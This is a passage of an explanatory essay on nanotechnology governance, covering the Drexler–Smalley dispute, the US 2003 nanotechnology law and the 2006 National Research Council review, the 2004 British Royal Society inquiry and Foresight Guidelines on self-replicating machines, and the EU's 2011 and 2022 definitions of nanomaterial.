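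Kaplan and Radin give editors much of the responsibility. They introduce the term "para-scientific media" for publications closely tied to scientific journals that also seek readers in other expert communities. They argue that Drexler and Smalley each used Chemical & Engineering News to shape the field, while its editors recruited them to present many uncertainties as two opposed positions. Such a controversy attracts readers, but in Kaplan and Radin's account it also influenced policy and research agendas and made nanotechnology look like a field divided by an unavoidable choice.

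The feature fits this account. Baum introduced the letters by asking whether assemblers are "physically possible", a yes-or-no question. Asking which reactions a positioned tool can perform would have been closer to the actual disagreement, and a chemist could have begun to answer that in the laboratory. But the format was only partly to blame. Drexler opened by accusing Smalley of misrepresenting him, and Smalley had declared self-copying nanobots impossible two years before the magazine brought them together.

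Scientists had also started to draw this boundary before either publication. In June 1992 Drexler testified by invitation at Senator Al Gore's hearing on technologies for a sustainable world, where he presented molecule-by-molecule control as the basis of cleaner manufacturing. Gore was enthusiastic. McCray describes how, in the same decade, many researchers worked to separate their laboratory work from ideas that seemed to them like science fiction. The chemist David Jones, reviewing a book about the field, compared nanotechnology to an exhibit in a "freak-show" of boundless technical optimism. Other critics complained that enthusiasts were using up political goodwill that working scientists had earned. By the time of the letters, a magazine would ask Smalley, a chemist, to speak for nanotechnology's mainstream, with Drexler as the challenger.

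### How "molecular manufacturing" became "molecular self-assembly"

Drexler asked in both of his letters for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing, which Congress had nearly ordered. In February 2003, Representatives Sherwood Boehlert and Mike Honda introduced a bill to give the federal nanotechnology programme a basis in law. Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, testified at a hearing on 9 April. According to the House Science Committee's summary, she suggested that the technical community study the feasibility of what nanotechnology might do.

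The House Science Committee took up the bill on 1 May. Its report to the full House, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), records that David Wu proposed a study of manufacturing at the molecular scale and Brad Sherman proposed one on safety. Members adopted both amendments by voice vote. They rejected an amendment to reserve at least 5 per cent of the money for research on social and ethical effects.

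The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003) had a section headed "Study on molecular manufacturing". The National Academy of Sciences was to examine the state of the technology, the main barriers and the relevant research, then seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the Academy was to estimate when it might be possible on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda. NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* records that the House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) describes a debate of almost three hours, in which nearly everyone favoured nanotechnology and members mostly discussed its possible effects on society.

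The final law, which began as a Senate bill, followed in December. The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years and also changed the study.

| | House bill, May 2003 | Final Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | "Study on molecular manufacturing" | "Study on molecular self-assembly" |
| Subject | Feasibility of making materials and devices at the molecular scale | Feasibility of molecular self-assembly for making materials and devices at the molecular scale |
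| Required contents | State of the technology, barriers, relevant research and, if possible, a consensus on feasibility | No list |
| If feasible | Estimated date of commercial use and a research agenda | No such requirement |
| Deadline | Three years after enactment | First general review, due by 10 June 2005 |
| Safety study | Self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the distribution of molecular manufacturing, among other subjects | Self-replicating machines and their release into nature, among other subjects, without molecular manufacturing |

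The drafters changed the main sentence very little, inserting a method, "molecular self-assembly", before the phrase about manufacturing materials and devices at the molecular scale. But self-assembly means that molecules come together without outside direction, as the parts of a bacterial ribosome do in a test tube, and chemists already knew this was possible. A committee could therefore answer yes to the new question without considering a machine that puts molecules in place.

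Congress kept the study of safety rules for self-replicating machines but no longer asked anyone to assess whether such machines were feasible.

Supporters of molecular manufacturing blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group for companies that worked on nanomaterials and similar products. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed the idea of a plot. But according to a 2004 article in The New Atlantis, another Alliance official had already told a reporter that the group approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The article favours Drexler and reports the admission second-hand, so it is not conclusive evidence.

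Modzelewski's explanation is better evidence that the change was deliberate. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* repeats his comment to the journalist James Pethokoukis that neither legitimate scientists nor, in the end, Congress had any interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". He defended the new wording as a rejection of Drexler's proposal, which is also how its opponents understood it. Pethokoukis guessed that a drafter had swapped "assembly" for "replication". The texts do not support this, since the feasibility section of the House bill had referred to manufacturing, and self-replicating machines stayed in the safety section.

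It is harder to say what Congress as a whole wanted. Members had praised nanotechnology in Drexler's terms. Michael Burgess, for example, spoke on the House floor of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". A 2005 editorial in The New Atlantis infers from such speeches that Congress wanted to spend at least some of the money on molecular manufacturing. But Congress passed the law without the study that might have justified that spending. It seems more likely that members liked the language and left the details to staff and interested groups. Smalley's 2001 article could have influenced the Act's wording, but the letters in Chemical & Engineering News could not have, because they appeared only two days before it became law.

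### What the 2006 committee found

The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, took on the work. Its committee held a workshop in February 2005 and heard from both sceptics and supporters of molecular manufacturing. One reviewer told the workshop that if the committee did not look into the subject, "we can all go home!" The council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) explains that members first considered self-assembly for materials and devices, as Congress had asked. They then chose to add a broader question, whether manufacturing systems could build complex, many-part systems with molecular precision. This addition restored much of what the House had wanted.

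Their answer on self-assembly was yes, within limits. Manufacturers already used it for membranes and for simple medical sensors. The difficulty is that plain self-assembly has no way to correct errors. If each part has a chance p of going in wrongly, the share of products with no error at all is

yield = (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of parts. With one error per million parts, 99.9 per cent of objects with a thousand parts would be perfect. For objects with ten million parts, the figure would be about one in 22,000. Practical factories avoid this by sorting, purifying and restricting how parts can move, and living cells have their own methods of correction. The committee could find no sharp line between self-assembly and these more elaborate processes, but it noted that, as a process grows more complex, more of the information has to come from a control system instead of the molecules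 themselves. The Act's wording therefore covered one end of a range, and Drexler's factory was at the other.

On the broader question, the committee looked at two existing technologies. One was the printing of circuits on silicon, which in 2006 could make wires 90 nanometres wide. The committee estimated that if manufacturers kept halving the smallest size every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about forty years. Eight halvings of 90 nanometres give about 0.35 nanometres, roughly the spacing of atoms in a solid. The committee warned that silicon transistors would stop working before then, so the industry might lose its reason to keep shrinking circuits.

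Laboratories had already worked at that scale, though very slowly. Most experiments moved metal atoms on smooth metal, where the atoms stayed in place only at extremely low temperatures. A few experiments dealt with stronger bonds. Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues had used a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen, then used current from a sharp tip to remove chosen hydrogen atoms. The exposed spots could react with other chemicals, and the pattern survived at room temperature. In 2004 Australian researchers used this method to place single phosphorus atoms in a silicon crystal. These results showed that position can control where some strong bonds form, but not that a machine could build another machine.

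The other technology was engineered biology, and the committee's examples of it weaken Smalley's argument about water. Scientists had found or made enzymes that work at high temperatures and pressures, and the protein complex that releases oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in ordinary watery surroundings. Researchers had also inserted artificial amino acids into proteins and fitted a protein motor with a chemical switch. Many biotechnologists expected such systems to become the basis of future manufacturing. This approach resembled the first stage of Drexler's 1981 plan, but it did not support the plan's final stage, a dry factory.

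The committee acknowledged that Drexler's technical arguments draw on accepted science, and it did not find that molecular manufacturing violates any physical law. But many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. The tools needed to build his structures did not exist, and a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and energy efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". The best research path could not be predicted either.

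Committee members compared the work to two other exercises in visionary engineering: Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, and the study of "space elevators" hung from hypothetical carbon nanotube cables. Rockets reached orbit in 1957, but nobody has built a space elevator. These different outcomes fit the committee's decision not to say whether Drexler was right.

This was a fair reading of the evidence, and it supported neither Smalley's claim of impossibility nor Drexler's confidence. But it gave Congress none of the practical answers the House bill had sought, such as a date or a research agenda. The committee recommended funding investigators who could produce "experimental demonstrations that link to abstract models and guide long-term vision". It also wanted the separate scientific communities to agree on research that biochemists were not already doing,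 on the critical early experiments, and on proof-of-principle studies that would be valuable in themselves. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* treated this as encouragement. That headline is defensible, but the committee proposed no programme, budget or agency to carry out the experiments.

### Molecular manufacturing since 2006

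In 2007 two organisations outside the government, the Foresight Institute and Battelle, published a research roadmap for "productive nanosystems", their term for nanoscale systems that make other atomically precise structures. Battelle is a non-profit that helps run several national laboratories. The roadmap emphasised DNA, proteins and scanning probes, which researchers could already use, and treated advanced factories as a distant goal. Its order of work resembled the step-by-step route in Drexler's second letter.

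The Energy Department later took a modest interest in the field, which it called atomically precise manufacturing. Its manufacturing office held a workshop in 2015 and then supported several projects. One recipient, the Texas company Zyvex Labs, was developing Lyding's method of removing hydrogen from silicon into a practical way to make devices. The department wanted to save energy, for example with membranes that have exactly placed pores, and didn't need a self-copying machine for that. These projects were closer to the demonstrations the 2006 committee had recommended than to the coordinated national effort Drexler wanted.

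Some of the techniques involved now work well. The Australian research on phosphorus atoms led to Silicon Quantum Computing, a company that builds experimental quantum processors from atoms placed in silicon. Protein design, the starting point of Drexler's 1981 plan, has advanced even further. In 2024 David Baker received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, sharing it with Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who were honored for an AI system that predicts the shapes of natural proteins.

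Researchers have also made direct progress on mechanically guided reactions. In 2025 a large group that included Freitas and Merkle reported that specially made molecules standing on a silicon surface could pull hydrogen atoms off the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope when the tip approached them. The surface carries the tools and the tip is the workpiece, which reverses the usual arrangement. The experiment adds a reaction to Smalley's list, and the group expects the approach to work with other elements. But the list is still short, and removing an atom is much simpler than building a part.

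As of 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler or a nanofactory that can make a large product. Researchers can design proteins, fold DNA into chosen shapes and place atoms on a few well-prepared surfaces, but they cannot yet combine these abilities in a machine that builds its own successor. Smalley was right to doubt that such a machine was near. His stronger claim, that it can never exist, remains unproven, as does Drexler's claim that a nanofactory could work as he calculated.

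Congress ordered a one-time study and has not asked for another. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act's specific funding authorisations for agencies ended with the 2008 fiscal year, although much of the rest of the Act has no expiry date. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, recommended ending or substantially revising the law (PCAST, 2023). It reasoned that the programme had succeeded and the field had matured, with nanotechnology fully established in government and industry. That is true of nanotechnology in the broad sense, but many of the experiments that the 2006 committee recommended for molecular manufacturing have still not been done.

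## The British inquiry of 2004 and the rules proposed for self-copying machines

While Congress was deciding what to ask the National Academies, the British government ordered its own inquiry into nanotechnology. Some of the pressure for it came from the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation known for campaigning against genetically modified crops. In January 2003 its report *The Big Down* called on governments to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials until their effects on health, the environment and society had been assessed. The proposed moratorium mainly targeted particles that companies were already making. ETC also warned of runaway replication, but considered engineered living organisms ("green goo") a more likely source than Drexler's machines.

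In April the Mail on Sunday reported that Prince Charles had read ETC's work and was worried about grey goo. The prince wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the expression and considered planet-eating robots science fiction. He was concerned about whether anyone was studying the risks of the real products. By then, however, newspapers had been linking British nanotechnology to grey goo for more than a year.

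Lord Sainsbury, the science minister, commissioned the inquiry in June 2003 from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the Royal Academy of Engineering. HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering report* (2005) traces its origin to January 2003, when the Better Regulation Task Force, an official advisory body, named nanotechnology as a field likely to cause public concern and told ministers to have clear policies ready. Ministers had also been through a difficult public argument over genetically modified food and wanted debate about new technologies to start early. Officials therefore already had reasons to want an inquiry, and the prince's reported worry probably hastened it.

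### How the inquiry divided the subject

Ann Dowling, a professor of mechanical engineering at Cambridge, chaired the working group. Its members included scientists, engineers, a philosopher, social scientists and people from two public interest groups. They called for written evidence, questioned witnesses and held workshops. They also commissioned a survey of about 1,000 people, of whom 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology and 19 per cent could offer any definition of it.

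Sainsbury had asked the group to define the field, identify its risks and estimate when its most far-reaching applications might arrive, so molecular manufacturing was within its remit. The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), published on 29 July, used the plural because the group found that the technologies had little in common except their scale, from about 0.2 to 100 nanometres. The group therefore judged their risks separately.

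The group discussed self-copying machines in a short annex. It found no evidence that anyone would develop them in the foreseeable future and advised regulators to focus on more pressing matters. It also said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, and no interest in building them from industry or mainstream scientists. The claim about the literature was too strong. Drexler's 1981 paper had appeared in the proceedings of the American National Academy of Sciences, and in 1997 the journal *Nanotechnology* had published Ralph Merkle's scheme for joining small parts into large products. These designs were theoretical, and the group could fairly have called them undemonstrated.

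The group was mostly concerned about nanoparticles and nanotubes that are both manufactured and free, meaning not fixed inside another material. A nanotube fixed in a tennis racket is unlikely to reach anyone's lungs, but the same nanotube as loose powder might. This criterion is a better proxy for hazard than size alone because it accounts for exposure. There was some evidence that certain materials are more toxic as nanoparticles, possibly because they have more surface area for their weight, but nobody knew how widely this held.

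The group rejected ETC's moratorium, yet several of its recommendations were strict:

- Factories and laboratories should treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as hazardous, and keep them out of waste as far as possible.
- Nobody should release free nanoparticles deliberately, for example to clean polluted soil, until research had shown that the benefits outweighed the risks.
- Regulators should treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance.
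- An independent scientific committee should assess nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them in consumer products, and labels should list them.
- The government should pay for a research centre on the toxicity and spread of nanoparticles, at £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years.

The recommendation on new substances was meant to close a gap in the law. A company had to notify the authorities before selling a chemical that was missing from a European inventory of substances on the market by September 1981. The inventory identified chemicals by composition, so a company could grind a listed substance into nanoparticles that behaved quite differently and sell them without this notification.

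### What the government accepted

The government agreed that free nanoparticles were the priority and set up two committees, one to coordinate policy across departments and another, chaired by the environment department, to bring together regulators and public research funders. According to CORDIS's *UK pledges to review nanotechnology regulations*, Dowling welcomed a commitment to minimise releases and protect workers until more was known. Ministers also accepted independent reviews of their progress after two and five years.

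The government did not accept the two recommendations that would have required the most money or effort, a research centre and new research funding. In Soft Machines' *Nanotechnology uncertainties and (missed) opportunities*, the physicist Richard Jones doubted that the research committee had the authority to make funders set money aside. He also noted that the notification rules would not change and that the Health and Safety Executive, which polices workplaces, saw no gaps in its own regulations. BioEd Online quoted Robert May, the Royal Society's president, as saying that Britain must not "squander" its lead by failing to pay for the research on which regulation would depend.

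The Council for Science and Technology, the government's senior scientific advisers, published the first of the independent reviews in 2007. It described the risk of exposure as low because companies still made engineered nanomaterials in very small quantities. But it said that a government claiming to take a precautionary approach had to investigate their effects. Its main criticism was that the government still had no strategic programme of toxicology research, even though officials took this half of the subject seriously and had set up committees on it. Binding rules written specifically for nanomaterials came later, mostly from the European Union.

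### A factory without free-ranging replicators

Seven weeks before the British report appeared, Drexler himself had tried to end the concern about grey goo. His co-author was Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which he and Mike Treder had founded in 2002 to prepare governments for molecular manufacturing. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a short paper in the journal *Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Drexler (2004) explained in detail why a fixed factory makes free-ranging replicators unnecessary.

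According to the argument, a runaway replicator would have to move about, protect its machinery from stray chemicals and sunlight, carry a complete set of plans and a computer to read them, break down whatever it found into raw material, and build a copy of itself, all in one tiny package. The working parts of a factory need only the last of these abilities. Workers or machines deliver purified raw material, a computer sends instructions, and the fabricators sit fixed in rows. The Foresight Institute compares a fabricator removed from the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

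Phoenix and Drexler conceded that early proposals, including Drexler's own, had focused on small self-replicating machines. They did not rule out a runaway replicator, but thought somebody would have to build it deliberately and with great difficulty, and they wanted governments to prohibit anything resembling one. Freitas and Merkle make a similar argument in their book and warn that the sort of people who write computer viruses might see a replicator as a challenge.

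The paper kept the exponential growth that had made assemblers economically important, because factories could still make the parts of more factories, but people would decide whether they did. It predicted that weapons would be a greater problem than replicators, because they would be easier to make and more attractive to investors. Safe factories would not solve that problem, and the paper discussed the whole subject in the context of arms control.

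Both authors also stood to gain if people stopped worrying about grey goo, which had become the main reason for scientists to avoid their subject. This motive does not make the engineering argument wrong. Whatever the chances of building either, a general-purpose machine that forages outdoors is clearly harder to design than a stationary one with a supply line.

### The Foresight Guidelines

The only detailed rules for molecular manufacturing, the speculative branch of nanotechnology, came from the people who hoped to develop it. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and its sister organisation, the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California. The twelve participants included Drexler, Merkle, Christine Peterson and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. Neil Jacobstein, who led the later discussions, wrote most of the revisions to the rules.

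The participants were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Bill Joy's essay appeared in April 2000. They invited Joy to a session that May, where he proposed requiring developers to carry insurance. Soon afterwards, they put version 3.7 online for comment.

Freitas and Merkle, who both helped to draft that document, reprint its rules. The central one is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The design rules offer several ways to ensure this, and they work by different means:

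| Design rule | How it would limit a replicator |
|---|---|
| Artificial "vitamins" | The machine depends on a fuel or compound that does not exist in nature, so it stops when the supply does |
| Broadcast instructions | The machine carries no plans of its own and acts only on signals from outside |
| Encrypted plans | Any copying error scrambles the whole plan, so the faulty copy does not work |
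| Termination dates | The machine shuts down after a set time |
| Audit trails | Investigators can trace where a replicator came from |

The most ingenious rule, on encryption, is meant to keep the machines from evolving. Living things evolve because a small error in copying DNA usually leaves most of the instructions readable, and occasionally the altered organism does better. If one wrong digit makes the whole decoded plan unreadable, natural selection has no slightly altered offspring to favour. The physicist Freeman Dyson liked this idea best, though he thought the Guidelines as a whole were perhaps "a bit too cautious".

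Version 4, of October 2004, incorporated the argument of Phoenix and Drexler's paper. Earlier drafts had assumed that developers would use replicators and tried to make them safe. Under the new version, developers were to design molecular manufacturing systems without replicators, and to use replicators for other purposes only in "approved and controlled circumstances". Jacobstein also recast the rules as scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments would mark themselves from 0 to 5 on each point. This was a poor format for safety rules, because a company that had built a replicator able to survive outdoors might lose as few as five of the 40 marks available on the eight-point industry card.

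The drafters also had trouble defining a self-replicating machine. They described it as one that contains both the equipment to build devices like itself and the instructions for doing so. A desktop factory that stored its own plans would qualify, even though it could neither move nor feed itself, but it would not qualify if its plans arrived by cable. Because the definition did not require the ability to forage, which is what makes a replicator dangerous, it included machines that the drafters considered safe.

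The sixth version is Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006). It defines an "autonomous replicator" by the same two conditions and allows controlled replicating systems in medicine, environmental monitoring and security. Freitas and Merkle disagreed about medicine because they thought no device meant for the human body should copy itself, since a factory could make it more simply and a doctor could inject it. Jacobstein also discusses "immune systems", defensive machines that would seek out hostile replicators, and acknowledges that an attacker might turn them against their owners.

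### Why the Guidelines had no legal force

Zyvex, the Texas company that later worked on removing hydrogen atoms from silicon, became the first corporate supporter of the rules in June 2000. Two of its scientists, Freitas and Merkle, had helped to write them. No government adopted the rules. They came closest to becoming law in the House nanotechnology bill of 2003, which, according to Freitas and Merkle, used wording from the rules for its safety study. The final Act kept some of the rules' subjects, including encryption and defensive technologies, but only as topics for the National Academies to consider.

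The drafters modelled their rules on the guidelines that the National Institutes of Health issued in 1976 for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. Those guidelines were not a statute either, but the agency could withdraw grants from institutions that ignored them. Jacobstein observes that privately funded laboratories also followed them, although they did not have to. The Foresight Institute had no grants to withdraw. To address this, James Von Ehr, the head of Zyvex, suggested that public funders require a pledge of adherence from anyone they paid to develop advanced nanotechnology. But the federal programme had no budget category for molecular manufacturing, so agencies had few grants to which they could have attached the condition.

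The biologists of the 1970s were also regulating experiments they were about to do with organisms they already had. By contrast, no laboratory was near building a replicator, and a company selling nanotubes had nothing to gain by endorsing a document about machines that might escape. Jacobstein acknowledges that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation "made acceptance difficult". In his 2006 text, he says the rules would have to become more specific before they could support an enforceable legal framework.

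The drafters did not ask for a treaty because they feared that strict international rules would handicap the countries that obeyed them. They argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective could leave the technology to the remaining 0.01 per cent. The Foresight Institute later turned to the International Organization for Standardization. *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* complains that three years of work there had not produced a ratified definition of "nanotechnology".

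### Evidence and public trust

Critics suspected that the British inquiry was meant to calm people down. Corporate Watch (2004), a group that campaigns against big business, wrote that Sainsbury had already declared nanotechnology free of social problems and wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists call it safe. The government was open about part of this aim, saying that it wanted a society "confident about the governance, regulation and use of science and technology". In his foreword to the government's response, Sainsbury wrote of addressing public concerns without overburdening industry.

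The report was probably not written mainly to reassure the public, since the working group told factories to treat their own products as hazardous. Corporate Watch conceded that the findings vindicated the campaigners. Writing in Physics World, one member of the group presented the report as a dose of common sense amid scare stories and promises of riches. The group dismissed the fear of self-copying machines, which had little evidence behind it, and took up the less dramatic concern about toxicity, on which toxicologists had some data.

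The inquiry was right to give nanoparticles priority over self-copying machines, because people were breathing nanoparticles at work in 2004 and nobody could build a replicator. Its reasoning about whether replicators were possible was weaker. Mainstream scientists' lack of interest was weak evidence about the physics, since many of them were avoiding the subject to protect their reputations and funding. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology complained that the academies had dealt with grey goo but passed over molecular manufacturing, including the cheap weapons that worried Phoenix and Drexler more than grey goo did.

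When a decision is based on the absence of evidence, someone needs to check whether evidence has since appeared. The independent reviews could have done this, and in 2007 the Council for Science and Technology reported that no development since February 2005 had raised new issues. But neither the academies nor the government had specified which laboratory results would be enough to reopen the question of self-copying machines.

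## How Europe and the United States wrote nanomaterials into law

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, reviewed existing laws in 2008 and found that none specifically mentioned nanomaterials, but it concluded that the laws covered the risks in principle. The European Parliament wanted something firmer, and in April 2009 it called for a comprehensive, science-based definition. The Commission responded with its *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011). A recommendation is not binding by itself, but the Commission wanted lawmakers to copy the definition into the rules for chemicals, medical devices and other products, where it would help decide which companies had to supply extra safety data.

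The European Commission kept the range of 1 to 100 nanometres, which American agencies had used to sort research, but removed the word "approximately" so that manufacturers could tell clearly whether a material counted as a nanomaterial. It also dropped the requirement that the material have new properties. The Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) explains that officials wanted to avoid concepts such as "novel property", which are hard to enforce and may change over time.

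A definition based on size alone would have covered almost everything, as Roco had warned, so the Commission included only materials made of particles. This excluded a block of ceramic with nanoscale pores, however unusual its behaviour. Officials reasoned, much as the British inquiry had, that people and wildlife are more likely to come into contact with particles than with structures embedded in a solid. The definition covered particles of any origin, so welding fumes could qualify as well as products designed in a laboratory, but each law that used the definition could narrow it.

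### At least half the particles

Under the 2011 text, a material is a nanomaterial if at least 50 per cent of its particles, counted by number, measure 1 to 100 nanometres in one or more external dimensions. A flake 20 nanometres thick and 5,000 nanometres wide therefore counts. So does a small particle stuck to others in a larger clump, because it may keep its special properties or later come loose. Titanium dioxide particles still absorb ultraviolet light when fused together. The Commission also counted as nanomaterials three forms of carbon that can be thinner than 1 nanometre: graphene flakes, single-wall carbon nanotubes and fullerenes, which are hollow cages of carbon atoms.

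The Commission acknowledged that neither the upper size limit of 100 nanometres nor the 50 per cent threshold for the share of particles had a firm scientific basis. Its scientific committee on emerging health risks had advised that the size limit rested on general consensus and that no evidence showed it was the right one. The committee had suggested a particle threshold of only 0.15 per cent. Roughly that share of a normal distribution lies more than three standard deviations below the average, so the test would have depended on whether a powder's smallest particles were nanoscale, whatever the size of its typical ones.

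The Commission thought that such a low threshold would cover too many common materials. It chose 50 per cent of particles so that the name "nanomaterial" would describe most of the particles in a material. Lawmakers could still set a threshold as low as 1 per cent where concerns about the environment, health, safety or competitiveness justified it.

### Counting against weighing

Counting particles can give a very different answer from weighing them. Suppose that 1 per cent of a powder's mass consists of spheres 50 nanometres across and the other 99 per cent of spheres 1,000 nanometres across, all of the same density. The mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its diameter, so each large sphere weighs 20³, or 8,000, times as much as a small one. The number of small spheres for every large one is

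(0.01 ÷ 0.99) × 8,000 ≈ 81

About 99 per cent of the particles are therefore nanoparticles, so the powder easily qualifies as a nanomaterial, although nearly all of its mass is in particles ten times the size limit. Mixing one gram of the small spheres into eight kilograms of the large ones would be enough to reach the 50 per cent threshold.

Chemical industry associations in Germany and the United States preferred a threshold of 10 per cent by mass, which this powder would not meet. Many ordinary industrial powders also contain some very fine particles, and companies complained that materials with a long record of safe use would be classed as nanomaterials. The Commission kept a threshold based on particle number because a few large particles can outweigh a huge number of small ones, so a measurement by mass can miss the small ones. One grain a millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion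 particles of 100 nanometres. The Commission did not argue that number is the best measure of a harmful dose, since the best measure varies with the material and the kind of injury.

The 2011 text also allowed a quicker test that measures surface area. For a sphere of diameter d,

surface area ÷ volume = 6 ÷ d

At 100 nanometres this comes to 60 square metres per cubic centimetre, which the Commission used as its threshold. A laboratory can measure the surface area of a dry powder by finding how much nitrogen gas sticks to it. A result above 60 was enough to classify a material as a nanomaterial, but a lower result did not rule it out. The example powder is a nanomaterial even though its surface area is only about 7 square metres per cubic centimetre.

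### Maynard's objection and Stamm's reply

In July 2011, three months before the Commission adopted this text, Andrew Maynard argued in the journal *Nature* that regulators should not define nanomaterials at all. Maynard, who directed the University of Michigan's Risk Science Center, had strongly supported a definition five years earlier. He had explained his change of mind that April in Nanowerk's *Why we don't need a regulatory definition for nanomaterials* (2011). He wrote that particles can enter living things once they are as small as tens of micrometres, and can do harm at any size from there down to a few nanometres. The mechanisms vary with size, and shape and chemistry also matter. He knew of no rule specific to the nanoscale, so he saw no scientific case for regulations specific to it.

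Maynard also objected to the Commission's process. One of its officials had reportedly said that the definition would ultimately be a policy decision. Maynard took this to mean that producers and consumers could not rely on evidence of harm to determine how the law treated a product. He thought the scientific committee had strained to support a definition because nobody had allowed it to ask whether one was needed.

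In *Nature*, he instead proposed a list of nine or ten attributes, including size and surface area, with values that would trigger action. NANOTEC's *Don't Define Nanomaterials*, a summary of the article, also mentions that shape, porosity and chemistry affect risk.

Hermann Stamm of the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, replied in August. The Centre had helped to prepare the definition. *JRC-IHCP Argues for Definition of Engineered Nanomaterials* (Bergeson, 2011) reports that he considered a definition "urgently needed" and thought size was the best parameter for a broad one, though he accepted that new evidence would require revisions. He conceded that nanomaterials are a mixed group. NANOTEC's *Risk Factors* quotes his aim of identifying a general class of materials for attention, "whether they are benign or hazardous".

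Maynard wanted a definition that would identify dangerous materials, and size is a poor way to do that. Stamm wanted a signal that officials should ask questions about a material. Size was more workable for this than a list of attributes, because in 2011 nobody could have said which values of porosity or surface chemistry should trigger action. A company would also have had to measure everything on the list just to learn whether the law applied.

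But Stamm's argument is strongest when the signal leads only to questions. If a law also requires a label or special approval, a broad definition burdens the makers of harmless materials, and customers may read the word "nanomaterial" as a warning. The Commission sided with Stamm and stated that its definition should apply "without regard to hazard or risk".

### The trouble with measuring

To apply the definition, a company has to count particles, which many common laboratory instruments cannot do. Some shine a laser through a suspension and calculate a range of sizes from how the whole sample scatters the light. The result gives extra weight to large particles, and analysts can reliably convert it into particle counts only if the particles have a regular shape and are all about the same size. In those cases, it is usually already obvious whether the material meets the definition.

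Clumped particles are harder to count because most of these instruments register a clump as one large particle, while the definition requires a count of the small ones inside it. An electron microscope can often show the small particles, but not every laboratory has one, and an analyst still has to decide where one fused particle ends and the next begins. Irregular particles also have no single width, so an analyst might measure the narrowest gap between two parallel lines that enclose the particle's outline, or the largest circle that fits inside it. Two careful laboratories can therefore disagree about whether a powder close to the threshold meets the definition.

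In its review, the Commission judged that probably no method will ever work for every nanomaterial, but that existing ones were good enough for most regulatory purposes. It expected companies to need the measurement mainly when preparing regulatory files, and rarely in daily production. The Joint Research Centre (2025) announced two certified reference materials, titanium dioxide and barium sulfate, to make nanomaterial testing more reliable, after laboratories had been applying the definition for almost fourteen years.

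### A review eight years in the making

The 2011 recommendation called for the Commission to review the definition by December 2014 and to consider in particular whether to raise or lower the 50 per cent threshold. The Commission began with a survey in the summer of 2013. It invited 255 people and organisations, and 63 replied, about two-thirds of them from companies and trade associations. Most respondents wanted changes. The Joint Research Centre published three reports in 2014 and 2015, and the last set out the options that became the basis of the new text.

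A plan published in 2017 included one more consultation, which the Commission held in May and June 2021. It received 137 responses, more than half from industry. Despite the complaints about the definition, 78 per cent of respondents agreed that a common one makes the law more efficient and consistent. The Commission adopted the new definition on 10 June 2022, seven and a half years after the deadline.

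The delay affected other laws. Officials responsible for food and cosmetics had begun to consider replacing their own definitions with the Commission's, but when the review started under the update clause, which was meant to keep the Commission's definition current, they decided to wait for the outcome.

| | 2011 text | 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | Material "containing" particles | Material "consisting of" solid particles |
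| Share by number | 50 per cent, or as little as 1 per cent in special cases | Always 50 per cent |
| Thinner than 1 nanometre | Three named forms of carbon | Any long or flat particle that is over 100 nanometres in its other dimensions |
| Surface area per volume | Above 60 m²/cm³, the material counts | Below 6 m²/cm³, the material does not count |
| Particles over 100 micrometres in two directions | Included in the count | Analysts may leave them out |
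| Single molecules | Not mentioned | Not particles |

Several of these changes fixed drafting problems. The word "containing" had led some companies to think that one nanoscale ingredient could make a whole product a nanomaterial. The French, German and Spanish versions also used words for "contain", while the Dutch and Danish versions used words for "consist of". The Commission's guidance said that single molecules were not particles, so a strict reading of the rules included the smallest fullerenes, which were on the list of carbon materials, but excluded the larger ones.

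The Commission also reversed the surface-area test, which in 2011 could only add materials to the definition and since 2022 can only exclude them. It stopped using the test to add materials because a large surface area may come from pores inside big particles. It based the exclusion on measurements of many commercial materials, none of which had both a surface area of 6 or less and enough small particles to qualify.

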